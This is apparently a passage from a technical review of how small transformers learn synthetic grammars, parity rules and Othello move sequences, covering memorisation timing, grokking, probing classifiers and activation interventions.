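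The third test asked whether the model had learned the probabilities as well as the rules. At each position in a valid string, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the model's probabilities for the next symbol with the exact ones from the grammar, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

Here P(t) is the grammar's probability for symbol t and Q(t) is the model's. The result is zero if the two are equal for every symbol. The table gives the average for the hardest grammar, along with results from a test of the models' internal activations, described below.

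| Model | Divergence per symbol | Symbols nearest the root read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 0.00455 | 85.9% |
| Relative attention | 0.00043 | 93.5% |
| Rotary attention | 0.00060 | 94.2% |
| Attention based only on distance | 0.00093 | 93.9% |
| Fixed uniform attention | 0.00112 | 93.5% |
| Untrained network | – | 68.6% |

These small divergences add up over a string. Over 250 symbols, they total about 1.1 for the original design and 0.11 for relative attention. If the total divergence is D, measured in natural logarithms, the model gives valid strings a combined probability of at least e^(−D). At least roughly 90% of the strings written from nothing with relative attention are therefore valid, compared with at least about a third for the original design.

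### Why fixed attention beat the original design

Attention normally lets a model draw on different earlier tokens depending on what they contain. In the model with fixed uniform attention, the eight attention heads (separate copies of the mechanism) in every layer instead average the preceding 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens, whatever those tokens are. Yet this model's divergence was only a quarter of the original design's.

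The comparison is not quite fair, because the fixed-attention model was wider, with 1,024 numbers per token instead of 768. But width cannot be the whole explanation, because the variant whose attention depends only on distance also beat the original. That variant is a restricted version of the relative-attention model, which Allen-Zhu and Li built to the original's dimensions.

The more likely problem is how the original design represents position. It labels each token with its absolute place in the input, such as 37th or 212th, and the model has to compute distances from these labels. Allen-Zhu and Li joined their training strings end to end and cut the result into windows of 512 tokens, so a string could begin anywhere in a window. The original model therefore had to learn the same relation between neighbouring groups at many pairs of positions. It did learn to base its attention mainly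 on distance, which the other designs have built in.

The grammar also suits fixed windows unusually well. Each unit contains two or three units from the level below, so units grow at about the same rate as the windows. English is less regular, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that both restricted variants do much worse on ordinary text.

Another of their experiments suggests the same limit. They replaced each digit of an easier grammar with a word from that digit's class, much as "noun" can stand for any of a set of nouns. With 90 words, overlapping classes and uneven word frequencies, the fixed-attention model wrote valid strings with no starting text only 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the original and 93% for relative attention. Attention that can depend on context seems to help when a word's class depends on its context.

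In the journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) call uniform attention alone "surprisingly effective" and say that it motivated a follow-up study of new transformer layers. Because a model trained on this grammar can come very close to the true distribution without any attention that responds to content, a good score on a generation probe is not enough to infer the model's mechanism.

### Grammar symbols in the model's activations

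The training data did not include the nonterminals, which are hidden states of the source. To test whether the models represented them anyway, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict a property of the source from a language model's activations (the numbers it computes at each position). For every digit, the classifier had to predict the symbol above it at each level. For the final 2 in the string derived earlier, the correct answers would be 8, 12 and 13.

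The classifier was linear, so it could only add up weighted activations, but it could use the last layer's activations from the whole string. On the hardest grammar, it identified the symbols nearest the root with 85.9% accuracy for the original design and 93.5% for relative attention. With an untrained relative-attention network as the baseline, its accuracy was 68.6%, so much of the accuracy near the root requires no language learning. The evidence of learning is stronger in the middle of the tree, where accuracy was 94.3% for the original design and 44.6% for the untrained network.

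An untrained network is a useful baseline, but it does not replace a control task, in which the classifier has to learn arbitrary labels. The kind of training also mattered. DeBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing tokens, did as well as the GPT models near the digits but reached only 77.5% for the symbols nearest the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that DeBERTa can usually fill a gap from about 20 surrounding tokens, so its training does less to make it learn the larger units.

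In a second test, the classifier had access only to the activations at or next to a given position. It could still identify a unit when that position was the unit's end. This suits a procedure like dynamic programming, which needs a place to store the result for each stretch.

Such a procedure must also combine stored results. To recognise 3 3 1 2 as a 12, a model at the final 2 must attend to the second 3, where it has stored the 9. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this by subtracting the average attention at each distance and examining what remained. Tokens at the end of one unit tended to attend to the end of the adjacent unit, as the procedure requires.

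Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from these results that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. The evidence that the models hold the necessary information is good, but the evidence that they combine it in this way is weaker, because the attention patterns are only correlations. A stronger test would change the stored 9 to another symbol and check whether the model's predictions changed to match. Allen-Zhu and Li themselves point out that there are exponentially many ways to carry out dynamic programming, and that identifying which one a model uses is nearly impossible.

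The fixed-attention model also counts against the claim. Its attention cannot single out the ends of units, yet the classifier recovered the symbols nearest the root as accurately from this model as from the one with relative attention. The fixed-attention model might carry out some form of dynamic programming by other means, but attention to the ends of units cannot be necessary for learning the grammar.

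### Errors in the prefix

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how models completed prefixes that contained mistakes. Each digit in the prefix had a 15% chance of being replaced with a random one. A completion counted as correct if it would have been valid after the original prefix. Models trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30% of the time.

Poor performance on corrupted prefixes is weak evidence against rule learning. Even a program that followed the grammar perfectly could not validly continue most of them. To do well, a model has to guess the original prefix, and training on error-free text does not reward that skill.

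Adding errors to a tenth of the training strings was enough to largely fix the problem. The success rate rose to 79% when the training text contained random digits and to 82% when it had random errors in the symbols one level above the digits. It was 60% when the errors at that level followed a fixed pattern.

The improvement depended on a low sampling temperature. Under pure sampling, the models mostly wrote valid text after a valid prefix but kept making mistakes after a corrupted one. Without any prefix, they produced faulty strings about as often as such strings appeared in training. Next-token training should produce this behavior, because an error early in a string is good evidence that more errors will follow. At a low temperature, the models usually took the most probable next digit, which was still the correct one.

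A model may have learned a rule and still break it because its prompt resembles text in which people break it, so invalid output is ambiguous evidence of what the model has learned. Testing valid and corrupted prompts at several temperatures can partly separate these errors from those of a model that hasn't learned the rule.

### New combinations and deeper nesting

All the test strings in these experiments came from the same grammar as the training strings, with the same rules in the same proportions. Each level of the grammar has its own symbols, so a unit cannot contain another of its own kind in the way an English clause can contain another clause. The main grammars all have seven levels and produce a very large but finite set of strings. These grammars are a demanding test of long-range structure, but they do not show whether a model could nest units more deeply than in the training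 strings.

Later work gives some reason for doubt. *Unraveling Syntax* (2026) reports that small transformers tend to learn the component parts of a grammar in parallel rather than mastering the simpler ones first. An earlier version of that work also found that transformers struggle to learn deep recursion, in which units of the same kind are nested many levels deep, according to *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026).

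Allen-Zhu and Li's results are compatible with a model learning the levels in parallel. In the original design, after 2,500 training steps, their classifier identified the symbols just above the digits with 99.5% accuracy and those nearest the root with 68.7%, about the same as for the untrained network. The model started learning the lower levels earlier, but it continued to improve on them while it learned the higher ones.

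Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, tested a language model on new combinations of rules. They used transformational grammar, a theory in which rules turn one sentence structure into another. One rule turns "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher", and a second could turn that into a question. Their dataset has about 19,100 examples of single transformations and 3,900 of two applied in sequence. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on some pairs of transformations and tested it on two pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data.

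The model applied single transformations correctly 96.4% of the time but never produced an exact match for an unseen pair. That zero is limited evidence, because in the same set-up the model also scored zero on pairs it had seen in training. The versions with the intermediate sentence allow a better comparison. In those, the model got 82.7% of the seen pairs exactly right but only 4.9% of the unseen ones. When training omitted the intermediate sentences, the figures were 74.4% and 8.5%.

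This is a large drop, and the model was far larger than GPT-2. But the test used only two unseen pairs, and exact matching counts any other acceptable wording as wrong. Chen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to fine-tuning on small amounts of data. A model whose original training included many more combinations might do better.

In Pythia-410M, a model at GPT-2's scale, the difference between the activations for a sentence and for its transformed version grew steadily during training, and different transformations formed separate clusters. So the model distinguished the structures, but that doesn't mean it could combine them. Some of the separation may come from individual words, since passive sentences usually add "was" and "by".

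### How well artificial grammars stand in for language

Work on artificial grammars shows that surface statistics can reveal hidden structure. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculated the correlations between tokens in text from a probabilistic context-free grammar and showed that a learner can use them to reconstruct the grammar's hidden symbols. Correlations over longer distances reveal symbols nearer the root, and the size of the training set limits how much structure the learner can recover. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) extends this approach by deriving how performance should improve on such grammars and comparing transformers with convolutional networks, which combine nearby positions in fixed patterns. Learning statistics and learning rules are therefore not always alternatives,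 because a model may learn the rules from the statistics.

Rohweder and colleagues asked whether training on text from a grammar could also reproduce phenomena seen inside models trained on real text. They trained two 17-million-parameter models with the same design, one on a grammar that built documents out of sections, paragraphs and sentences, and the other on an n-gram source with a similarly uneven distribution of word frequencies but no larger structure. They compared both with OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language.

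They looked for three phenomena:

- Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.
- Function vectors are activations that carry a task from a prompt with examples to one without.
- The Hydra effect occurs when later layers compensate for the removal of an earlier one.

All three appeared in the model trained on the grammar, but none in the model trained on the n-gram source. The first two emerged at around 6,000 training steps. Induction heads developed similarly in OLMo-1B, although the Hydra effect was stronger in the small model.

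Rohweder and colleagues claim that hierarchy is sufficient for these phenomena, not that it is necessary. They acknowledge that earlier work found induction heads in models trained on sources without hierarchy. Their grammar has both nested units and hidden choices that affect long stretches of text, while the n-gram source they compare it with has neither. Training models on a source with such hidden choices but no nesting would help to show which of the two matters.

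These results make small grammar-trained models more plausible as stand-ins for larger language models, but they concern internal mechanisms and do not show whether the grammar resembles English. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) approached that question in *What's in a Tree?* by fitting a hierarchical model to real text. Their "tree-grams" predict the next token by merging neighbouring tokens, then merging the results, using hidden symbols learned from the text instead of written by a linguist. The tree-grams were trained mainly on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

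With up to about eight tokens of context, tree-grams predicted the next token about as well as is possible, according to the best available estimate. With longer contexts they fell behind deep transformers, though Das and colleagues say that poor optimisation might explain the gap. The tree's general shape is built into the design, so accurate predictions from short contexts do not show that the stories have the same structure. But a researcher can set a tree-gram's context length and complexity separately and use it to generate training text that is a middle ground between digit strings and English.

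## When rule learning and memorisation happen during training

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on new digit strings throughout, which left little to memorise. Most training sets are finite, and a model trained on the same strings hundreds of times can improve its predictions by memorising them as well as by learning a rule. A generation probe may therefore give different results at different points in the same training run.

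### Two times in one training run

Wang and colleagues studied this with the 36-bit source that the earlier 12-bit example was based on. Every group of bits in a string must contain an even number of ones. They used groups of 2 to 36 bits and trained each model on a fixed set of N different valid strings. Most of their experiments used diffusion models, which produce a whole string at once by gradually removing random noise. They also trained GPT-style transformers, which write one bit at a time. By their count, the transformers had about 11, 22 and 86 million parameters.

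The GPT-style models trained for 100,000 steps, with 256 strings per step. At 40 points during training, Wang and colleagues generated 2,048 strings by pure sampling. They used the results to define two times:

- The rule-learning time is the first step at which more than 90% of the generated strings are valid.
- The copying time is the first step at which more than 10% of them exactly match a training string.

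If the rule-learning time comes before the memorisation time, most of the output between the two is both valid and novel. Wang and colleagues call this interval the innovation window.

The GPT models learned the rule for groups of up to six bits, and larger groups took longer. The copying time hardly depended on the rule. For the 22-million-parameter model, it grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set:

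copying time ≈ 2.1 × N^0.97 steps

This gives about 6,700 steps for 4,096 training strings and about 50,000 for 32,768. In both cases, the model has gone through its training set about 400 times when copying begins. The table shows the predictions from the separate fits for each group size. These values are approximate because the paper rounds its coefficients.

| Bits per group | Possible valid groups | Copying time, N = 4,096 | Copying time, N = 32,768 |
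|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5,600 | 56,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 5,300 | 44,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 6,500 | 48,000 |
| 6 | 32 | 9,300 | 50,000 |
| 9 | 256 | 6,200 | 55,000 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 6,100 | 58,000 |
| 18 | 131,072 | 6,200 | 51,000 |
| 36 | 34 billion | 7,000 | 53,000 |

For these fits, Wang and colleagues raised the 10% threshold by the share of training strings that a perfect rule-follower would produce by chance. That share is usually negligible, but it reaches 12.5% for groups of two with 32,768 training strings.

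Large groups are hard because, as in the 12-bit example, a model that ignores even one of the earlier bits in a group can only guess the last one. The length of the stretch a rule covers matters much less. When Wang and colleagues required an exact number of ones across all 36 bits, their diffusion models learned this rule about as quickly as the rule for groups of two.

### Why copying follows rule learning

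With groups of six, the last bit of each group follows from the other five, so the rule determines 6 of the 36 bits. A model that follows the rule perfectly still needs 30 bits of information to specify a training string, whereas a model that has memorised all 4,096 strings needs only 12, because 2^12 = 4,096. Memorisation therefore continues to lower the training loss after the model has fully learned the rule.

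Wang and colleagues saw rule learning and memorisation at different places in the string. As the GPT model learned the rule, its predictions improved at the last bit of each group. When it began to memorise, it predicted training strings better than new valid ones from about the eleventh bit onwards. This happens so early because there are only 1,024 valid ways to write the first 12 bits, so each is shared by about four training strings on average. A model that has memorised those strings can often guess the next bit well, and a few bits later usually only one of them will still match.

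With 4,096 training strings, copying rose to nearly 100% of the GPT models' output within a few thousand steps. The diffusion model of similar size began copying only after roughly 460,000 steps and had still not reached 100% by 800,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random noise in diffusion training works like extra variation in the data, whereas a GPT model is trained on exactly the same prefixes again and again.

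### How the choice of checkpoint can reverse a conclusion

Groups of six are close to the limit of what the GPT models could learn from 4,096 strings. In repeated runs of the same experiment, the rule-learning time varied from about 2,000 to 20,000 steps. The fitted copying time was 6,700 to 9,300 steps, so the fastest run had several thousand steps to produce valid, novel strings before copying began. In the slowest run, copying probably began before the model reached 90% validity, so its high validity is poor evidence of rule learning.

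Accurate measurements of the fast run can support different conclusions, depending on the checkpoint. At 1,000 steps, the model generates mostly invalid strings, and a researcher might conclude that it can't learn the rule. At 4,000 steps, it generates valid strings that don't occur in the training set. At 50,000 steps, it generates little except copies. The result also depends on the size of the training set. With 32,768 training strings, copying would only just have been starting at 50,000 steps, and the same model might have looked like a good example of abstraction.

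A larger training set delays copying and leaves more time to learn a hard rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. The diffusion models failed to learn groups of six from 1,024 or 2,048 strings and succeeded with several larger sets, but only one of three runs succeeded with 65,536 strings. A larger model doesn't reliably help either, because it learns the rule sooner but also starts copying sooner. With 4,096 strings, the fitted copying time for the 86-million-parameter GPT model is about 3,400 steps, roughly half that of the 22-million-parameter model.

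Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, was more useful. In the GPT models, a moderately high setting of 0.3 gave the longest interval between rule learning and copying, and settings of 1 or more slowed both. Researchers can also look for the interval by tracking the loss on valid strings outside the training set, which falls as the model learns the rule and rises as it memorises.

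Output generated during the interval may still show some effect of memorisation. Wang and colleagues counted the bits that differed between each generated string and the nearest training string. In the diffusion models, this distance was already shrinking before the copying time, even among valid strings that were not copies.

### Recombined groups

Wang and colleagues found that, for groups of up to 12 bits, most of the valid groups their diffusion models produced also occurred in the training set. They therefore attribute the novel valid strings mainly to the recombination of groups, which they call "combinatorial creativity".

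However, a model that followed the rule perfectly would also have produced almost no new groups at six or 12 bits. There are only 32 valid groups of six bits, and 4,096 training strings contain 24,576 groups, so each valid group appears about 768 times. Even at 12 bits, more than 99% of the valid groups should occur in the training set. Many new valid groups were possible at 18 and 36 bits, but the diffusion models didn't learn those rules.

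The parity results show that models can combine valid groups without copying whole strings, but not whether the models learned the rule or a list of valid groups. Leaving some groups out of training, as in the 12-bit example, would test this better.

### Grokking

Earlier work had found the opposite order, with memorisation before rule learning. In 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues described "grokking", in which a small network gets nearly all its training examples right long before it does well on new ones. The usual example is modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 7, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

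In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested how the order of rule learning and memorisation depends on model size. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all possible divisions modulo a prime p and tested them on the rest. To measure memorisation separately, they trained the same models on random answers, which follow no rule.

The smallest models learned neither the training examples nor the rule. In somewhat larger ones, accuracy on training and test examples rose together. Grokking appeared consistently only in still larger models, roughly at the size where memorising random answers became faster than learning to divide. The size at which the two tasks took equally long correlated with the size at which grokking began, but didn't match it exactly.

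Memorisation time depended on how much of the model's capacity the training set would fill. If f is that fraction, Song and Ye's fit is:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f) passes through the training set

For p = 113, there are 6,328 training examples, and random answers to them would contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimate that their models can store 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising the answers would take about 55,000 parameters. By their formula, a model with twice that many parameters needs about 3,100 passes through the training data to memorise the answers, and one with four times that many needs about 190. The time needed to learn division fell less steeply with model size, so larger models were more likely to memorise first.

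Their fits also predicted that for primes above about 168, no model size would grok consistently, because memorising such large training sets would take too long. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested showed a delay in all ten runs. So in both studies, a larger training set delays memorisation more than it delays rule learning.

The difference in order probably comes partly from the tasks. In modular division, the rule determines the whole answer, so a model that has learned it has little to gain from memorising examples. In the parity strings, most bits are random even under the rule, so a model that already writes valid strings can still lower its loss by memorising examples. Grokking is therefore only one way training can go, and a rise in valid output late in training may have another cause.

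### How much a model can memorise

Song and Ye take their measure of capacity from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). Morris and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's design and 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. Since random sequences have no structure to learn, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The number of bits memorised is the total information in the dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode it with the model's predictions.

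As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. If the same rate holds for the largest GPT-2, its capacity is about 0.7 gigabytes. Its training text, WebText, is 40 gigabytes and would be several times too large to fit even after good compression. This is consistent with how rarely GPT-2 copied long passages.

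The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to store. In a 2024 study of synthetic facts, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Song and Ye reported an even lower capacity for answers to arithmetic questions.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text, and report that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalise. This seems to conflict with the parity results, where the GPT models learned the rule before they started copying, although they were far below capacity. Once the rule is known, 4,096 strings with groups of six contain at most 123,000 further bits, and the models could store hundreds of times as much.

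The two studies' results conflict, perhaps because they compared different things. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, most of them after very long training. Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. A model with a small training set could generalise early and then memorise so thoroughly that testing it at the end would reveal no sign of the earlier generalisation.

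In the web-text experiments, Morris and colleagues gave models the first part of a 64-token sequence and checked whether they completed it exactly. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed training sequences about as often as unseen ones. Models can therefore reproduce some training text exactly because it is predictable, so researchers need a baseline from unseen text before they attribute exact matches to memorisation.

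### Whether memorisation and learning can be separated

The start of memorisation also depends on how a researcher defines it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compared three definitions on strings from probabilistic context-free grammars. Each looks at the model's loss on one training string:

- Under the recollection measure, memorisation starts when the loss falls below a fixed threshold.
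- Under the counterfactual measure, it starts when the loss falls below that of a second model, which has trained for the same time without the string.
- Under the contextual measure, it starts when the loss falls below the lowest value that the second model ever reaches on the string.

The contextual measure is the strictest of the comparisons with a second model because it accounts for everything the model could have learned about a string from the rest of the language. The recollection measure does not, so it counts a string as memorised even if the grammar makes it easy to predict.

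Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings of different frequencies through one training run, and the measures disagreed about the order in which the model memorised them. By the recollection measure, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the training set, and the others after 10 and 12. The other two measures reversed this order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar rules with the rest of the training set, so a second model that has not seen it still predicts it well, and the first model has to do even better to count as having memorised it.

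Ghosh and colleagues then examined each model at the point in training when it predicted new strings best. For a grammar with highly varied strings, the model had memorised none of the strings according to the recollection measure, but nearly all of them according to the other two measures. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that some memorisation is unavoidable for a model to learn a language as well as it can. Their evidence is experimental, and they set a low bar by counting any advantage over the second model, however small, as memorisation. Their main results also come from fine-tuning Mistral-7B, which is several times larger than the largest GPT-2 and had already been trained on ordinary text.

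Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained much smaller models from scratch. Their artificial language had six categories of ten tokens each. A valid string contained one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a token from the sixth category at the beginning or end. The training set contained half of the 100,000 possible sequences from A to E.

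The models were judged by the probabilities they assigned to whole strings, not by the text they generated. A model that gives each of the 60 tokens equal probability needs 35.44 bits to encode a six-token string. A model that has learned the grammar but has no information about which strings were in the training set needs 20.93 bits. Any reduction below 20.93 bits on training strings must come from memorisation.

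In all three models, the number of bits needed for training strings and for new strings first fell together towards 20.93. In the smallest model, both stayed near that level for a million steps. In the larger two, the number later fell below 20.93 for training strings and rose above it for new ones. By the end, the largest model gave almost every training string a higher probability than a typical new string.

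Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott conclude that generalisation comes first and gradually gives way to memorisation. They present this as evidence against the account by Morris and colleagues, but their evidence has the same limitation as the parity results, since it follows individual models over time. The experiment's design may also explain part of the gradual change, because the training set contains half of all possible strings. Even perfect memorisation would therefore save only one bit per string, compared with 18 bits in the parity example with groups of six.

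These studies show that researchers can separate rule learning from memorisation when they know the exact probabilities of the source, at least on average over many strings, but the separation is a matter of degree. The copying time in the parity experiments is best understood as the point when memorisation becomes obvious in the output. A measure based on the model's probabilities would probably detect it earlier.

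### Word patterns and facts in the same corpus

Real text also contains facts, which a model must memorise because no rule predicts them. A model that completes "The capital of France is" correctly has learned a specific pair of words, but it may not be able to recall the pair in a new sentence. *Stats or Facts* (2025) introduces a small artificial corpus that combines word patterns with facts, so that researchers can vary each separately. It reports that when each fact appears in too few contexts, models can fail at factual recall, at word patterns or at both.

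*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes in detail a corpus with the same basic design. Each fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, such as "France" and "Paris". The other tokens come from one of ten templates. A template specifies how likely each of these tokens is to follow another, and where the source and target go. The templates can differ in their token patterns, the positions of the facts, or both. There are 100 facts, and each appears in between 10% and 90% of the templates during training.

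Behnia and colleagues tested a model by giving it the first half of a 50-token sequence, including the source token, and letting it write the rest. They checked separately whether it put a fact token in the right place, whether that token was the correct target, and how closely its predictions for the other tokens matched the template. They tested each fact in templates where it had appeared during training and in templates where it had not.

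With familiar combinations, the models eventually did perfectly on all three tests, even when each fact had appeared in only one template. With new combinations, the results depended on how the templates differed. When only the token patterns varied, models trained with few templates per fact still put fact tokens in the right places, but their predicted probabilities for ordinary tokens became less accurate with long training. When only the positions varied, these models had trouble placing fact tokens, but still predicted ordinary tokens well. A single score for valid output would not have distinguished these two problems.

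Models that saw each fact in many templates learned the facts more slowly, so after 3,000 or 4,000 steps they could do worse on new combinations than models that had seen less variety. By 16,000 steps, the models that had seen more variety were ahead. Some models that saw very little variety never learned to recall facts in new templates, however long they trained.

Behnia and colleagues traced part of the problem to the layers that convert tokens into activations and activations back into token probabilities. When they took both layers from a model trained on varied data and kept them fixed, the rest of the network could learn to generalise even from the less varied data. The architecture was therefore capable of a better solution, and the failure came from how training proceeded. The main models were far smaller than GPT-2, with four layers and only 32 numbers to represent each token. Models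 with one and ten layers gave similar results.

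## Games and programs: does the model track a hidden state?

Allen-Zhu and Li read the hidden symbols of a grammar from their models' activations but did not test whether changing those activations would change the output. Researchers have run that stronger test on models trained to continue lists of moves in board games. A list of moves is convenient because it determines the board position at every point without stating it.

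### How a list of moves hides the board

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the middle of an 8 × 8 board. The players take turns adding a disc, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript records only the square of each new disc, such as C5 for the fifth square in row C.

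The first few moves already show the difficulty. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Suppose black opens with C5, which turns D5 black. If white replies with C6, black can play E3, which traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and the black disc on E5. If white replies with E6 instead, E5 turns white and E3 becomes illegal, because row E no longer contains a black disc. Whether E3 is legal depends on the colour of E5, but E5 never appears in a transcript because that square has a disc on it from the start.

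A model could memorise the legal replies to every two-move opening, but memorising stops working later in the game, when there are far too many possible sequences and one move can flip discs in several directions at once.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known model of this kind is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. It has GPT-2's general design, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose, and the input doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

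They then gave each version the beginnings of games it had not seen and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version may have done worse than the random-game version because its training set was much smaller, because that set contained only the kinds of moves that strong players make, or both.

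To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games that never opened with C5. C5 is one of four possible openings, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%. The model cannot have been recalling whole games, but it may have been reusing smaller patterns, since similar arrangements of discs arise after the other openings. Different sequences of moves can even lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues point out.

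### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues next trained probing classifiers to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear classifiers were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Classifiers with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7% in the model's best layer, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

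The problem was the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear classifier using these labels read the same model's board with 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, compared with 75% using black-and-white labels.

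Such a large difference is possible because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To recover a disc's colour, a classifier has to combine who owns the disc with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot represent this combination. Neither fact helps on its own, just as one earlier bit did not help to predict the last bit of a group in the 12-bit example. Labels relative to the player also suit the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both sides. This explanation fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

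Later work suggests that the result does not depend on one model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples ("unsupervised grounding"). They also found that the features were very similar across models. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the original experiments.

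### Does the classifier work out the board itself?

The main objection to probing classifiers is that a classifier may learn the property it is supposed to find. In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, so even if a model's activations held only a list of the moves, a powerful enough classifier could learn the rules from its own training examples and work out the board. Its high accuracy would then reflect what the classifier had learned rather than what the model had.

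Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, the researcher assigns each word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. A set of random labels for word classes might begin like this:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| tired | adjective | noun |
| dog | noun | determiner |
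| slept | verb | noun |

No language model could have learned from its training text that "dog" is a determiner, so a classifier that predicts the control labels must have learned them itself. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, suppose a large classifier scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the control labels, while a linear one scores 96% and 71%. The large classifier is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear one. The linear result is therefore better evidence about the language model. In their own tests on word classes, Hewitt and Liang found that simple classifiers were more selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy.

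Control tasks have problems of their own. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the best way to solve such a task is to memorise a list of words, which makes it a poor match for a real linguistic task. Selectivity can also conflict with other evidence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

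Random labels are also a poor test of the objection for Othello. The worry is that the classifier works out the board from a stored list of moves, but no procedure could work out random labels from the moves. A better test is to give a classifier information about the moves without the language model. Garg (2026) did this in *How High Is 0.6?*, using a summary that recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all flips. The table compares the accuracy of classifiers given this summary and classifiers given Othello-GPT's activations.

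| Labels | Summary without flips | Activations, linear | Activations, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74% | 89% |
| Mine, yours or empty | 81% | 99% | 98% |

The 74% in the first row is not evidence that the model tracks flips, because a classifier that ignores them scores higher. Even the nonlinear figure of 89% closes less than half of the gap between the summary and a perfect reading, while the linear reading of "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of it. The original objection also applies least to this linear result, because a linear classifier has very little capacity to work out flips on its own. Garg's classifiers had fewer training positions than the original ones, so the figures for the activations are probably too low. The baseline may also be too low, because, as Garg points out, a summary that included even a rough estimate of the flips would do better.

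### Changing the board

If a classifier can accurately read the board from the activations, they contain information about the board, but the model may not use it. Li and colleagues tested this with interventions. They chose a position and a square, then adjusted the activations until their classifier gave a different colour for that square. Later layers could partly undo an edit made in only one layer, so the researchers repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves.

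Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position with edited activations, compared with 2.68 without the edits. This measure counts each wrong move twice, once for the illegal move that the model included and once for the legal move that it left out. The edited model therefore made about one wrong choice in every 17 positions.

A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that cannot arise in legal play. These edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's best evidence against memorisation, because no training game could have contained those boards.

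Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler method, adding a multiple of the linear classifier's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and got an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors. These results make it less likely that the more complicated edit, guided by a more complicated classifier, forced the right output in some way other than changing the model's representation of the board.

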